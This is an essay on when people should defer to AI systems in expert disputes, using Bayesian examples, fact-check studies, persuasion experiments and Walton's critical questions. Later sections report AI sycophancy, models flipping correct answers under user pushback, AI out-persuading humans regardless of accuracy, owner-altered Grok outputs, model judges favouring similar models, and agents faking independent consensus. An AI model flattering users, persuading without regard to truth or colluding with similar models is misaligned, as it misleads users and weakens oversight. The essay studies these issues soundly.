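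By definition, the parties to an expert dispute have already exchanged their evidence and arguments. If the oracle has read all of it too, its verdict already takes the losing expert's case into account. Her continued dissent adds no new evidence, so treating it as a rival authority would count her evidence twice, as Sara would if she set her everyday experience against Einstein's conclusion. To the expert, this may seem merely to restate the verdict, but she has a further reason to accept it. If she misjudged a step in a proof, the step will look just as sound to her when she weighs it against the verdict. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, makes a similar point about moral advice: a person who worries that her judgement is biased can't assume that further reflection will be free of the same bias.

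The reply is weaker if the expert knows things she has never managed to put into words. Mathematicians often feel that an approach will work long before they can say why. An expert in this position should try to say what the oracle missed and then ask it again, which Lange also recommends. She needs to check that it is responding to the new argument and not to her persistence, so she could ask a colleague to give a fresh copy of the oracle an equally long but worthless argument. If that copy also changes its answer, she has learned very little from the change in her own oracle's answer.

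### What experts lose by not forming their own views

Even when it is rational to believe the oracle, experts have something to lose if they stop thinking about the question. Lackey describes a person who comes to reject an authority she has relied on for years. Because she had no reason to look for other evidence or listen to opponents, she has little to fall back on. Preemption doesn't strictly require this. In Zagzebski's account, a person's own reasons still exist after an authority has preempted them, and she could use them again. But she would have only the reasons she had already collected.

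Lange worries about *expertise atrophy*, in which specialists who always defer to an AI lose the skill to check it. That skill helps to catch the AI's mistakes. In the earlier table, an expert who writes down her own answer before seeing the oracle's disagrees with it on 320 of 1,000 questions, including 35 of the 50 it gets wrong. If somebody can investigate the disagreements further, by running another test or waiting for more evidence, they can find those 35 mistakes without checking the other 680 answers.

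Suppose that, after some years of deferring, her own view is right only 60 per cent of the time. She now disagrees with the oracle on 410 questions, including 30 of its mistakes. At 50 per cent she would disagree on 500, including 25 of its mistakes, and the investigators would find as many mistakes by picking half of the questions at random. If she copied the oracle's view instead of forming her own, there would be no disagreements to investigate. Her final answers would be right 95 per cent of the time throughout, so nobody who looked only at those would notice anything wrong.

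Lange thinks his account reduces this danger because experts have to stay alert for the four conditions that would make them withhold deference. That gives them a reason to keep their skills but no practice in using them. A doctor who defers to an AI that is right nineteen times out of twenty could easily stop looking hard at the scans, even if she firmly believes she should. Having her record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's would probably help more. She could still adopt the AI's answer for the patient's sake, and the hospital would have a record of where they differed.

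In discussing Williams and Foot, Grundmann also distinguishes rational belief from useful action. Opponents who stick to their positions may advance a subject even when both ought to be less sure. Someone can therefore accept an oracle's verdict and go on working against it. A mathematician who was 95 per cent sure that Corollary 3.12 fails, because an oracle had told her so, might still spend a year trying to prove it. She would probably fail, but if the oracle had made a mistake, she would be one of the few people able to find it.

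## Why people who hear the same verdict may still disagree

Two sides in a dispute may still disagree after hearing the same answer from an oracle, even if both treat it as evidence and reason correctly. A well-known theorem seems to show that they would end up believing much the same thing, but it relies on an assumption that is rarely true of people in a real dispute.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

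In a 1976 paper called "Agreeing to Disagree", the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must give a claim the same probability if they meet three conditions:

1. They began with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities for everything before either of them learned anything privately.
2. Each has correctly updated those probabilities on what they have learned since.
3. Their current probabilities for the claim are *common knowledge*. Each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

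Two people can reach agreement without telling each other what they learned. Suppose Ruth and Carl know that a coin lands one way 70 per cent of the time, but have no idea which way. Each tosses it once in private. Ruth gets heads, so she is 70 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. Carl gets tails, so he puts the chance that it favours heads at only 30 per cent. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 50 per cent. In more complicated cases, people may need several rounds of announcements before they agree.

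The parties to an expert dispute know roughly what the other side thinks, so they come fairly close to meeting the third condition. If they still disagree, they have probably failed to meet one of the other two.

In mathematics, the second condition fails. Someone who reasoned perfectly would already know everything that follows from the axioms, and would be certain either that Corollary 3.12 follows or that it doesn't. Mathematicians need proofs because nobody can reason this way.

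In most other subjects, the main trouble is the first condition, a shared prior. Two economists who have read the same studies may have started with different views about how much a study of one country reveals about another. Some theorists think that people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities, so a difference in priors must come from a mistake or from some earlier information. Others think that the evidence often allows more than one reasonable starting point. Aumann's theorem doesn't settle this debate, because it assumes a shared prior. An oracle's verdict can't give the two sides a shared prior, because it only adds one piece of evidence to what they already have.

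### Ann, Ben and the oracle

Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Both think an oracle has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. A reliable oracle is right 95 per cent of the time, while an unreliable one answers by coin toss. The oracle answers that the claim is false.

If the claim is true, the chance of this verdict is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725. Ann's new probability that the claim is true is therefore

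(0.9 × 0.275) ÷ (0.9 × 0.275 + 0.1 × 0.725) ≈ 0.77.

The same calculation takes Ben from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The verdict also changes what each of them thinks of the oracle:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, before the verdict | 90% | 10% |
| Claim is true, after the verdict | 77% | 4% |
| Oracle is reliable, before the verdict | 50% | 50% |
| Oracle is reliable, after the verdict | 22% | 63% |

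Given what Ann believed, a reliable oracle had only a 14 per cent chance of calling the claim false, whereas a coin toss would do so half the time. The verdict of "false" is therefore evidence to her that the oracle is unreliable. Ben thought a reliable oracle had an 86 per cent chance of calling the claim false, so the same verdict makes him trust the oracle more. Before the verdict they disagreed only about the claim, and now they also disagree about how reliable the oracle is.

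Two people can hear the same verdict and still disagree without either making a mistake in reasoning. If one of them already has strong evidence against the verdict, that person may reasonably doubt the arbiter, just as we doubt an outdoor thermometer that reads 35°C while snow is falling.

More such verdicts can drive them further apart. Suppose they ask about a second, unrelated claim, which Ann again thinks 90 per cent likely and Ben 10 per cent, and the verdict is again "false". Ann's probability for this claim falls only to 86 per cent, and her trust in the oracle drops to 7 per cent. Ben's trust rises to 75 per cent.

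They would do better to test the oracle first on questions whose answers they both know. If it got ten of these right, both would be more than 99 per cent sure that it was reliable, assuming that its success carried over to disputed questions. After hearing its verdict on the original claim, both would think the claim was probably false, but Ann would still give it about a 32 per cent chance and Ben less than 1 per cent. These figures are almost exactly what they would have reached if they had been certain from the start that the oracle was 95 per cent reliable.

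This gap remains because the verdict changes both people's odds by the same factor. Ann began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and Ben with 1 to 9, so her odds were 81 times his, and they will still be after any verdict from an oracle that both trust equally. The difference stops mattering only when both probabilities are close to zero. For Ann to fall to 5 per cent, she would have to be sure that the oracle was right about 99.4 per cent of the time. It would need to answer more than 500 test questions without a mistake to support a figure that high. Under preemption, both would replace their own reasons with the oracle's verdict, so an oracle they took to be 95 per cent reliable would be enough to bring both to 5 per cent.

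Each could also have treated the other as an equally good judge. Their opinions would then have cancelled out, leaving both at 50 per cent before they asked the oracle. Its verdict would have moved both to about 28 per cent without changing their trust in it. They disagree about the oracle only because each gives their own judgement more weight than the other's.

### When the oracle becomes part of the dispute

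Ann and Ben can still test the oracle together if they agree on some questions and how to mark the answers. In his 1985 paper "The Logic of Deep Disagreements", the philosopher Robert Fogelin considered people who share much less. He thought that argument works only when people share background beliefs and ways of settling disagreements. In a *deep disagreement*, the parties disagree about which methods or sources to trust. Fogelin concluded that argument can't resolve these disputes, although people may still persuade one another by other means.

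Suppose a geologist thinks the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and a creationist thinks it is less than 10,000. They ask an oracle, which agrees with the geologist. The creationist objects that the oracle learned from geology textbooks, so it relied on dating rocks by radioactive decay, a method he rejects. The geologist offers to test the oracle, but she wants to ask it the ages of well-studied rocks, and he wants to check its answers against the Book of Genesis. They can agree to ask about the boiling point of water, but correct answers to such questions would give neither of them much reason to trust the oracle about the age of the Earth.

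The oracle's credentials have now become part of the dispute. English Catholics and Protestants had the same difficulty with the Church in the 1630s.

Fogelin may have been too pessimistic, though, because people who disagree about one method usually share others. Chemists tested radiocarbon dating, which works on the remains of living things, on wood from Egyptian tombs whose age historians already knew. A creationist who accepts the historians' dates can see that a method based on radioactive decay works for the past few thousand years. He could reply that decay was much faster before anyone was there to record it. But decay releases heat, so he would have to explain why the rocks didn't melt. He and the geologist are still far from agreeing, but they are now arguing about something both can investigate.

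An oracle could be very useful for finding methods that both sides accept, and neither side would have to trust the oracle's verdict on the original question.

### Three chatbots and one historical question

Even people who are willing to trust an AI have to choose which one. In February 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X and the company behind its chatbot Grok, shared answers to the question of whether the United States is on stolen land. Landymore describes three chatbots' replies in *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land*. Grok answered no and called the phrase a modern slogan that oversimplifies thousands of years of history. ChatGPT's short answer was yes, because settlers and governments had taken much of the land by conquest, coercion, broken treaties or forced removal. Claude called the question contested and gave the case for each side. Musk praised Grok for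 refusing to equivocate.

Landymore, who thinks the answer is obviously yes, then reported that Grok gave a very different answer when his publication asked it about the same thing. The new answer was that the country was largely built on Indigenous land, and that many historians and legal scholars describe the transfer of much of that land as theft, coercion or violation of treaties.

The chatbots' answers seem to differ less about what happened than about whether to call it stealing. Two historians could accept the same account of every war and treaty and still disagree about whether that word applies, as astronomers did about whether to call Pluto a planet. More factual knowledge wouldn't necessarily let a machine settle that kind of disagreement.

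The episode also shows how easily people can get the verdict they want, either by choosing a chatbot that tends to agree with them or by asking the same one repeatedly. If a chatbot gives the answer they want one time in five, and its answers vary independently, someone who asks five times has about a two in three chance of getting that answer at least once and having a screenshot to show their opponents.

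Chatbots also change their answers to much plainer questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, they usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation. But several models, asked when England had last won a major football trophy, gave the right answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

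One of the mistakes would have been hard for a reader to spot. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted the 2,316 July arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August itself. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was that correct and outdated answers came in the same confident tone.

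Two people who ask the same chatbot may get different verdicts. If they consult different chatbots, each may get a verdict that supports their own side. Those two verdicts then give an onlooker who trusts both chatbots equally no reason to favor either side.

### How far an owner can choose the answers

People may also suspect that a chatbot's owner has chosen its answer. In 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. AFP reported that Grok's owner, Elon Musk's company xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification". When an AI expert asked Grok who had probably made the change, it named Musk. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that AI assistants can fabricate results or give biased answers after people change the assistants' instructions.

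Kirschenbaum (2026) argues in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* that Grok is a tool for controlling what people on X take to be real. It replies publicly under posts that people ask it to judge, and Musk has said it will also help choose which posts they see. In November 2025 it told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus Christ. Musk said people had tricked it, while others suspected its training had taught it to flatter him.

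Kirschenbaum thinks Grok may be one of the cruder tools of this kind, and worries more about cases that are harder to notice, such as a doctor's diagnostic system that somebody has adjusted to suit an insurance company. The known episodes with Grok show that the people who run a chatbot can change its answers. But we can learn little from them about how common subtle interference is, since people noticed them only because the answers were so strange.

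Even a modest suspicion of interference can greatly weaken a verdict. Suppose an oracle is otherwise right 95 per cent of the time, but there is a one-in-five chance that its owner has rigged it to answer "false" to a particular question. Without that risk, a verdict of "false" would be 19 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. With it, the verdict is only 4 times as likely (0.96 against 0.24). A verdict of "true", which goes against the owner's wishes, would still be 19 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false (0.76 against 0.04).

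Ann and Ben could therefore disagree about how much a verdict is worth because they disagree about whether to trust the owner. Good results on other questions wouldn't reassure Ann much, since someone who wanted to rig the answer to one question could leave the rest alone.

Hanania (2026), writing in the magazine UnHerd, thinks an owner can steer a useful model only so far. When Google instructed Gemini to add diversity to pictures, the model produced images of black Nazis. When Musk tried to make Grok "anti-woke", it began to resemble fascist accounts, and he abandoned the experiment. Hanania doubts that anyone could build a model that reasons well about the widest range of topics but reflects Musk's view of political reality. He also expects most people to choose the most useful model they can afford, whatever its politics.

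This is a good reason to doubt that an owner could give a capable model an entirely false picture of the world without anyone noticing. But an owner could change its answers about one war or one product without going that far. Hanania himself says that Grok still has a subtle right-wing tilt. He also observes that people are influenced only if they believe they are getting the truth, which gives an owner a reason to hide any agenda.

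### Whether chatbots draw opinion towards the experts

Despite these worries, several writers think that chatbots will leave the public less divided. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this in a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". He says that social media moved power away from experts, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Hanania agrees, as does John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who thinks chatbots may resemble radio and television, which favoured the views of elites and experts because few people could afford to broadcast. Burn-Murdoch's evidence came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey (Language Log 2026, *AI ↔ Social Media?*).

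Social media companies make money by holding people's attention, which often rewards alarming or divisive posts. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI companies instead build their models mainly for businesses, such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, adds that different companies train their models in the same way on very similar text, so the models converge on one view of reality and often keep asserting it to people who don't want to hear it. Williams points out that the models can also answer one person's particular doubts politely and at length, which no mass medium could do.

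Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to the news site Hvylya, and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of chatbots. He also warns that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that it could be dangerous if people's views became less diverse. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, object that a company makes its money by capturing attention when advertisers pay for its free product. Free chatbots with advertising would then have some of the same incentives as social media, even if the business versions didn't.

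The argument seems fairly plausible for questions on which experts already agree. If nearly all doctors think a vaccine is safe, a chatbot trained on medical literature will probably give the same answer, and may persuade some people who would otherwise have believed a video. But in an expert dispute, there is no consensus to pass on. The chatbot might report that the experts disagree, which would be accurate but would not resolve the dispute. Or it might endorse one side, and millions of people might then become confident about something the experts had not settled, though their agreement would be worth no more than that of a guru's followers.

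### Fact-checks on X

X users publicly ask chatbots to settle their arguments by tagging the bot in a reply, so the platform offers some evidence of what happens when people do this. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks, made from February to September 2025 to Grok or to Perplexity, a rival AI service that also had a bot on the platform.

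When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate across the posts they both rated was at least 6.8 per cent.

On a sample of 100 posts, Grok matched human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite different figures from the same research, presumably from a revised version. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. By that measure, the bot did about as well as a professional. But the professionals disagreed on about two posts in five, so matching them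 at a similar rate is weak evidence that the bot is right.

Republicans made many more requests to Grok than Democrats did, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate, and Renault and colleagues note that earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and by crowds. Someone who thought most of those posts were true could conclude that the bots were biased, while someone who thought them false could conclude that the bots worked. Ann and Ben drew opposite conclusions about their oracle in the same way.

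In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from the bots Grok and Perplexity changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. When people knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. Knowing the source of a verdict can therefore divide people who might otherwise have reacted to it in the same way.

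Wack and Warren studied 47,899 later requests to Grok, from January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts they analysed either true or false. It rated 51.4 per cent of these true, so it wasn't simply confirming users' doubts. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of these verdicts. Excluding cases it couldn't resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2 per cent of the "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of the "false" ones. This is much closer agreement than in the earlier study, although the figures also exclude posts on which Grok's verdict was mixed.

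Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. A person on the losing side would usually have had to trust Grok's answer or look for the evidence themselves.

Many of the people who asked may not have wanted an answer. An AI that sorted the requests classed 24.4 per cent of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Two other studies, however, counted differently and put the share of jokes at about 5 and 10 per cent. Kirschenbaum describes such a request as a gambit, like moving a knight forward in chess. Someone who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent is unlikely to change sides if Grok agrees with the opponent.

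Tests of chatbots on false stories have had mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time and did better than traditional search engines. In the same month, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after the charity had written about them, so publishing a correction does not always stop chatbots from repeating an error.

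### Agreement without evidence

An AI might also end a disagreement by persuading one side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

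The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did.

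The advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims.

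Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This matters for an arbiter because a verdict is evidence only if the arbiter is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an AI could win over 48 per cent of its opponents whichever side it argued for. If it won Ann over to Ben's side, an onlooker would learn nothing about which of them had been right. The experiments were about policy, and the AI argued only for the proposals, so they don't show that AI is equally persuasive on both sides of a factual question. But they give little reason to expect that people would resist an AI when it was wrong. In the AI debates described earlier, the judge at least heard an equally capable opponent argue the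 other side.

Persuasion can lead people to the truth. Hanania cites a 2024 study in which chatbots weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for months, partly by answering each person's own arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work showing that AI can also persuade people to adopt such theories.

Much of the effect on people's policy views also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If an oracle persuaded the losing side of a dispute in this way, most of them might return to their old views within a year unless they kept talking to it.

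## What "the AI says so" is worth as an argument

People who consult an AI about a dispute often use its answer to argue against someone else. If a mathematician tells a colleague that an AI has rejected a proof, the colleague has to decide how much weight to give that report without having seen the conversation. People have long cited human experts in this way, and philosophers who study argument have worked out questions for assessing such appeals.

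### Walton's scheme for arguments from expert opinion

Logic textbooks often list the appeal to authority among the fallacies. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, thought this was too harsh, since nobody could get through a year without taking a doctor's or an electrician's word for something. His 1997 book *Appeal to Expert Opinion* treats it as a reasonable but defeasible argument, which means that its conclusion stands until somebody raises an objection that its user can't answer. The argument goes as follows:

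1. E is an expert in the field that claim A belongs to.
2. E asserts that A is true.
3. So it is plausible that A is true.

Walton attached six critical questions to the scheme, and each of them has a version for AI:

| Topic | Question about a human expert | Question about an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | Which model and version is it, and what is its record? |
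| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Has anyone tested it on questions of this kind? |
| Opinion | What did E say, and does it imply A? | What exactly did the user type, and what was the whole answer? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | Could its owner or the user have tilted the answer? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree with E? | Do human experts agree, and do models with different training? |
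| Evidence | What evidence does E have? | Does the answer point to evidence that other people can examine? |

The question about the field needs more care with a machine. A surgeon who can safely remove an appendix probably knows a good deal about the rest of the abdomen, because she had to learn about both. But software that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may be useless for finding rarer diseases on the same scans. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) call inferring general competence from success at one task a "fallacy of composition". They think people may be more prone to it when they picture the machine as having a mind. Lange's advice to hold back outside the domain in which people have validated an AI guards against the same mistake.

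It is also more important to check exactly what the source said when the source is a chatbot rather than an expert witness. Everyone in the courtroom hears the same testimony, but a chatbot's answer depends on how the question was worded and what the user told it earlier. A screenshot of the last reply can leave out both.

Walton later worked with computer scientists on argument-mapping software that gave the two sides different burdens. Someone who cites an expert has to support the claim of expertise if an opponent challenges it. But an opponent who suggests that the expert is untrustworthy has to give some evidence, because otherwise people could dismiss any expert just by asking whether she was honest. This rule seems fair for human experts, but it is too generous to chatbots, because researchers already have general evidence that their answers lean towards what the user wants to hear.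 Someone who cites a chatbot should normally have to show how they asked the question.

### An appeal that fails and one that succeeds

Suppose a number theorist cites an AI's answer that Corollary 3.12, the disputed step in Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, doesn't follow. A colleague who thinks the proof is sound asks her Walton's questions. The number theorist can name the model, but nobody has tested it on disputes like this one. Her prompt, "Why does Mochizuki's proof fail at Corollary 3.12?", assumed that the proof fails. Two other models gave the same answer, but they were presumably trained on the same papers and blog posts. When her colleague asks what evidence the AI gave, she shows him a clear summary of Scholze and Stix's 2018 objection.

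He already knew about that objection, so she has given him no new reason to change his mind. The corollary may well not follow, but her argument is weak evidence of that, because she would probably have got the same answer from the AI even if it did.

Breast screening is a better example. Two radiologists disagree about whether to call a woman back for more tests, and the hospital's software recommends calling her back. Suppose the hospital has tested this version of the software on 1,000 old disagreements, with images from the same scanners, and compared its answers with what doctors eventually found. Its 145 recalls would have caught 45 of the 50 cancers.

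The radiologist who opposed the recall now has a good reason to change her mind. The software's record comes from cases like this one, it saw only the image, and neither radiologist could influence it through the wording of a question. The software gives no reasons that she can examine, so it does badly on Walton's last question. But based on the earlier cases, the woman has about a 31 per cent chance of having cancer, and most doctors would recall her at a much lower risk than that. The radiologist could still oppose the recall if she knew something the software didn't, for example that the shadow is a scar from an old operation.

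This appeal succeeds partly because its conclusion is only that the woman should be recalled. The software's recommendation doesn't show that she has cancer, and she probably doesn't. The two radiologists can agree to recall her while still disagreeing about what the shadow is.

### Testimony, an instrument reading or something new

Walton's scheme is about experts' assertions, but the radiologists used their software more like a thermometer. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI is better compared to an expert or to an instrument, and the answer affects what someone who cites an AI has to show.

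On most accounts, testimony requires a speaker who intends to communicate. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* presumes that present AIs have no such intentions, so their output isn't literally testimony. The thesis proposes reasoning about AIs as if they were human testifiers, provided they are similar in the ways that matter. People could then keep using Walton's questions, except those that depend on a speaker's motives.

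*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) argues that the comparison between AI and instruments also fails. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through a gas frees electrons, which free more electrons until the charge is large enough to measure. Because this physical process connects the device to the world, people can trust it without knowing the theory, as early astronomers trusted telescopes before anyone could explain how lenses magnify. A computer simulation has no such connection, but its programmers know which mathematical principles it applies and when those principles hold. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, produces its answers with a learned mathematical function, and nobody can yet state the general rules that this function follows.

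Duede thinks trust in experts isn't a model for trusting neural networks either. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has examined the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that "the chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere", and that it must end with a person who has the evidence. Even if a neural network had reasons for its output, nobody could inspect them. Duede still believes scientists can be justified in trusting these networks, but he concludes that the justification must be of a new kind, which might come from experiments on the networks themselves.

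He also denies that a good record is enough. Training can produce many models that do equally well on a test but behave very differently in use, and the real world contains more strange cases than most tests do. A good record is still evidence, but we should be careful about what it supports. The ethicist Alex John London, cited by Lack and colleagues, points out that doctors often prescribe drugs because trials have shown that they work, without knowing precisely how. The hospital's 1,000 cases support following the software on similar images, just as a trial supports giving a drug to patients similar to those who took part.

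Duede's article appeared eleven days before ChatGPT, and he was mainly thinking of systems that predict or classify. A current chatbot can also produce an argument. It may be impossible to tell whether that argument led to the answer, but a reader can still check whether it is good. Duede accepts that opacity doesn't matter when people can verify an output independently, as mathematicians do with a proof in Lean.

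Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems aren't experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to a university announcement, IBME's *New Publication*, they allow that AI can have a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. They think a person who properly uses an AI can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert.

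A source can be reliable without understanding anything. Sailors have good reason to trust a printed tide table, for example. Understanding is more useful when a case is unusual, because someone who knows why a method works can often tell when it won't. On the hybrid view, the number theorist should work through the AI's objection until she can defend it, then present it as her own judgement instead of citing the AI as an independent expert. Her colleague could then question her about it, although she might have come to share the AI's mistake.

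In 2026 the philosopher Boisseau also attacked the popular comparison between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI is a new case of something that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If so, a person who cites an AI may need to give both its record under similar conditions, as one would for an instrument, and reasons that an opponent can question. The number theorist's appeal had neither. The hospital had only the record, which was enough to decide whether to recall a patient but would not be enough to decide whether a proof is valid.

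### Answers that follow the asker

By asking why the proof fails, the number theorist encouraged the AI to assume that it does. An AI may also pick up a user's opinion from earlier in the conversation and present it as its own. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with users or flatters them more than it should.

Two studies from 2025 show how far AI models can go in agreeing with users. Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues found that 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In "SycEval", Fanous and colleagues disputed three chatbots' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The chatbot switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 44 per cent of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. Even with these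 corrections, a chatbot that gives way to good and bad objections alike provides little evidence of whether a particular objection is good. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and they may be better or worse.

Suppose a chatbot's own judgement is right 90 per cent of the time, but in 30 per cent of conversations it gives whatever answer the user seems to want. If Ruth reveals that she thinks a claim is true, the chatbot will agree with her 93 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 37 per cent of the time when it is false. Starting from even odds, its agreement raises the odds that she is right to only about 2.5 to 1. If it contradicts her, the odds are 9 to 1 that she is wrong, because it contradicts her only when it uses its own judgement.

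Carl, who disagrees with Ruth, can ask the same question in a fresh conversation and hint the other way. If the chatbot's own judgement stays the same, he and Ruth will get opposite answers 30 per cent of the time and learn nothing from them. When they get the same answer, it is worth the full 9 to 1 as evidence. Two opponents who each ask in their own words and compare answers will therefore learn more than one person who asks carefully. Comparing answers won't help if the model has learned a mistake that it repeats to everybody.

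### When five models agree

Someone who doubts one chatbot may ask several. Suppose five independent sources are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If all five give the same answer, the odds that it is correct rise from even to 1,024 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4). If the five are copies of one source, the odds rise to only 4 to 1.

Rival companies' models fall somewhere between these cases, and a fairly small overlap in their errors brings them close to the lower figure. Suppose each of the five is still right 80 per cent of the time, but on one question in a hundred they all make the same mistake because they learned it from the same text. If their errors are otherwise independent, their unanimous answer now raises even odds to about 33 to 1. If they share a mistake on one question in ten, the odds fall to about 5 to 1, hardly better than one model's answer would give.

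In "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap after accounting for accuracy, and found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so asking one AI to check another may provide less of a check than it seems to.

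Later in 2025 Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models". On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some of the overlap may be because one wrong option was more plausible than the others, as it might be to people too. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

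The same thing could happen to human experts who consult AI separately. IVSC's *The Damages Expert's New Blind Spot?*, an article about experts who estimate losses for court cases, describes a 2025 study that compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. The models' answers to everyday questions varied much less than the people's. The study was about preferences, so it doesn't show that models make the same errors. Still, if the experts on both sides of a lawsuit consult similar models, they may arrive at similar figures, and a judge could mistake these for two independent estimates.

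Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add that AI agents might deliberately produce material that seems to come from many independent sources. A model searching the web could then find an apparent consensus. Anyone who cites agreement among models should therefore be able to explain why the models' errors would differ, and the fact that five different companies built them does little to explain it.

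### Why people grant machines authority

People find appeals to an AI persuasive even though they are often this weak. Webb Keane, an anthropologist, and Ambuj Tewari, an AI researcher, suggest in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that people grant chatbots authority partly because nobody can see how they reach their answers. Many traditional ways of seeking divine guidance are similarly obscure. Someone who consults the Hindu Ram Shalaka, for example, puts a finger on a random square in a 15-by-15 grid, and a counting procedure leads from there to a verse of scripture. Because the verse is picked at random, nobody's interests seem to have influenced the answer.

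This is an argument by analogy, and opacity can't be the whole explanation, because people also trust calculators and railway timetables, which aren't mysterious. The analogy does suggest why some people take a chatbot for a neutral party. Unlike a random square, though, a chatbot may tend to agree with the person using it.

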